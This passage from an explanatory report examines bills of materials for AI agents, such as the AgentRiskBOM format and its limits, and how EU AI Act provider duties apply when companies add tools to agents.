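*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) presents a fuller format and a program that compares versions. The format records what an agent is allowed to do, including its tools, memory, credentials, approval rules, logs and ability to delegate work to other agents. It refers to existing software lists for packages, so a company would keep both. A company can also mark a field as unknown, which is better than omitting it because a reviewer can see what still needs an answer.

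The researchers compared four formats on 16 subjects, giving one point for full coverage and half a point for partial coverage. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, an ordinary software list scored 1, and two formats for AI models scored 1.5 and 2. The researchers chose the subjects and awarded the points themselves, and 13 of the 16 are subjects that only AgentRiskBOM covers at all. The comparison shows that a software list has no place for an approval rule or the scope of a credential, but it doesn't show that AgentRiskBOM leads to better reviews, because nobody used the lists to review an agent.

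Dutta and Moharir wrote lists for 13 open-source projects. Seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools. The records needed to investigate an incident were weak throughout. Coding agents had the highest average score for these records, at only 34.6 out of 100.

Two of the 13 projects, AutoGen and CrewAI, are themselves frameworks. A list for AutoGen as Microsoft publishes it would cover only the framework, as a framework review does, so each developer would still have to write a list for the finished application.

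To test the comparison program, the researchers made 33 random changes to the lists, such as adding a tool, removing an approval rule or turning off logging. The program found all 33 and identified the type of each. Because the researchers edited the lists directly, the test shows that the program can find differences between two structured files, but not how often developers who change an agent also update its list. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the result applies only to changes recorded in the format.

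AgentRiskBOM also calculates a risk score. A second formula with different weights ranked the agents in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order), but it gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", to only 46% of them. The score may help an auditor decide which agents to examine first, but the labels are too unstable to use in approving an agent.

### What a list cannot prove

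A bill of materials is not proof of its own completeness. If the shop's developer forgets to list a tool, comparing two versions of the list will not reveal the omission. Generating the list from the source code helps, but AgentFlow, which can do this, tended to miss functions developers had written themselves. An auditor can also compare the list with the tools the application sends to the model, which would reveal a forgotten tool but not a browser that is already logged in to the payroll system.

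A list also doesn't prove that its entries are true. The entry "Payment key, refunds only" is the developer's description of a setting held by the payment company, and an auditor has to check it there. The entry "An employee approves every call" could describe an application that automatically approves every request. The mismatches that Shi and colleagues found in the descriptions of MCP tools could just as easily appear in a bill of materials.

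Hashes solve part of this problem. If the build software calculates them automatically, a change to the refund function will show up even if the developer forgets to update the permissions. The auditor will know that the code changed, but not what the change does.

Chu claims that attacks like the one through postmark-mcp are "structurally undetectable" without a bill of materials for agents. This overstates what a bill of materials would have added. The entry for the malicious version would have shown a new version number and hash, as it would for any harmless update, and the same permission to send email as before.

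A list of separate tools can also miss what they do together, such as the token leak through `get_news` and `sync_prefs`.

A bill of materials is therefore best used as a set of claims to check. The auditor can see from it which credential to look up and which approval to test, and if the developer signs it, the shop knows whom to ask about a false entry. Dutta and Moharir likewise present their format as an aid to review, not a safety certificate.

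### When a builder becomes the provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives legal duties to some of the companies in this chain. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops a system and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name, while a deployer uses a system. A company can be both, and the shop probably is, because it built its agent for its own use.

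Most of the duties discussed here apply only to high-risk systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that these include systems intended for particular uses in eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and law enforcement. They also include certain AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal demonstration that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.

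These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A company that changes someone else's system can become its provider. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if the company does any of the following:

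- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the modified system counts as a new system and should undergo a new assessment.

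For the shop's customer-service agent, adding `issue_refund` probably triggers none of this. Paying refunds does not appear to be one of the uses in Annex III, so the agent is not high-risk, and the shop has no conformity assessment to compare the change against. This would be true whether the tool could pay out £50 or £50,000, because the classification depends mainly on what the system is for, and a new tool can greatly expand what the agent can do without changing its purpose.

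The same kind of addition could have a different result in recruitment. The cases below are adapted from Schnurr's examples, except for the rejection tool, which is new.

| Change | Likely result | Reason or open question |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool that filters job applicants. | The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. | It has given the system a purpose listed in Annex III. |
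| A retailer buys an assessed system for ranking applicants and adds a tool that emails rejections without approval. | The retailer probably becomes the provider. | The vendor's assessment may have allowed for such a tool. |
| Staff use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs, then rank the applicants themselves. | Uncertain | How closely must the assistant's work be connected to the decision? |
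| An agent with access to a company's systems ranks applicants, although nobody deployed it for recruitment. | Uncertain | Has anyone changed its intended purpose? |

Schnurr's list of changes that may affect compliance includes external tools and agent scaffolding, which supports the likely answer for the rejection tool. But the list is a proposal for official guidance and has no legal force. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which helps implement the Act, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities among suppliers.

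Whether an added tool is a substantial modification also depends on how broadly the original provider wrote its assessment, so an auditor has to read that assessment to tell. If a vendor assessed its ranking system with a range of possible tools, customers could add those tools without a new assessment. A narrower assessment would save the vendor work but leave more of it to customers.

Schnurr thinks the rule on changed purposes is poorly suited to the agent in the last row. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. An agent with email, a browser and access to company files can do something outside that purpose without anyone changing those documents.

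Combining several systems causes a similar difficulty. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to estimate each patient's surgical risk, and two other systems use the result to advise on anaesthesia and monitor recovery. An update to the first system might not count as a substantial modification if it was planned in that system's assessment. But it could still make the other two less reliable, because their makers had tested them with the old risk scores.

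Chu notes that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk agents but does not specify which steps of an agent's 30-step plan a person should oversee.

### What suppliers have to provide

When a company becomes the new provider of a system through one of the three changes in Article 25, the original provider stops being the provider of that system. The amended Article 25 still requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation.

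As an exception, the original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A platform could put this in its terms, and a customer that ignored it would take on the provider's duties without a right to the platform's documents. As worded, the exception would not help the vendor of the ranking system, which was already high-risk.

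The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Commission notes that the AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

This duty does not apply to tools and components, other than general-purpose AI models, that a supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page says that developers of free components should be encouraged to document them, but not required to meet these obligations to the companies that use them.

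The exemption probably covers many of the parts that a framework review misses. If the retailer built its recruitment agent with an open-source framework, a free MCP server and a free skill, it might have no written agreement with any of their makers, but it would still have to show that the whole system complied. It could at least read their code, which it could not do with a closed remote server.

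Remote servers make the exemption harder to apply. Suppose a company publishes its MCP server's code under an open-source licence and also runs the server for paying customers. The published code seems exempt, but it is less clear whether the paid service is. This matters because the running server may not match the published code.

The duty to make such an agreement does not apply to the shop's refund agent, because the agent is not high-risk. The shop can still ask the courier and the payment company for similar terms in their contracts, but a small shop may have little power to insist on them.

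### Who can review an added tool

Framework makers have a good reason not to answer for every application. Microsoft could not have known that a developer would write `issue_refund`, which key the tool would use or how much money the shop could afford to lose. If Microsoft had to approve every custom tool, it could hardly publish a general-purpose library. The shop's developer, however, knows the tool exists and can change it in minutes.

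But the shop may know about a tool and still be unable to review it. It cannot inspect the model or the courier's code, and its developer may never have done a security review. Schnurr also warns that a low threshold for becoming the provider of a high-risk system could impose heavy duties on many organisations that merely use a general assistant. The think tank's series received support from companies including Microsoft, which sells such assistants, though the paper states that the views are the author's own. The concern is still reasonable, since a school with no technical staff could do little to meet a provider's duties.

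The developer's lack of access better supports requiring suppliers to share information than leaving the assembled agent without a reviewer. A framework maker can't judge the refund tool, but it could provide a command that lists every registered tool with its approval setting. HubSpot could state which combinations of permissions and triggers it has tested. The payment company could offer a key that permits only refunds below a set amount. The shop would still have to write the entry for `issue_refund`, but it could check most of the lines without AI expertise.

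Some developers still won't be able to review the tools and frameworks they add. They can pay someone else to do it, choose a product whose maker tests the whole agent, or give the agent less access. For example, a shop that can't tell what a free payment server does can let its agent draft refunds and have an employee enter them by hand.
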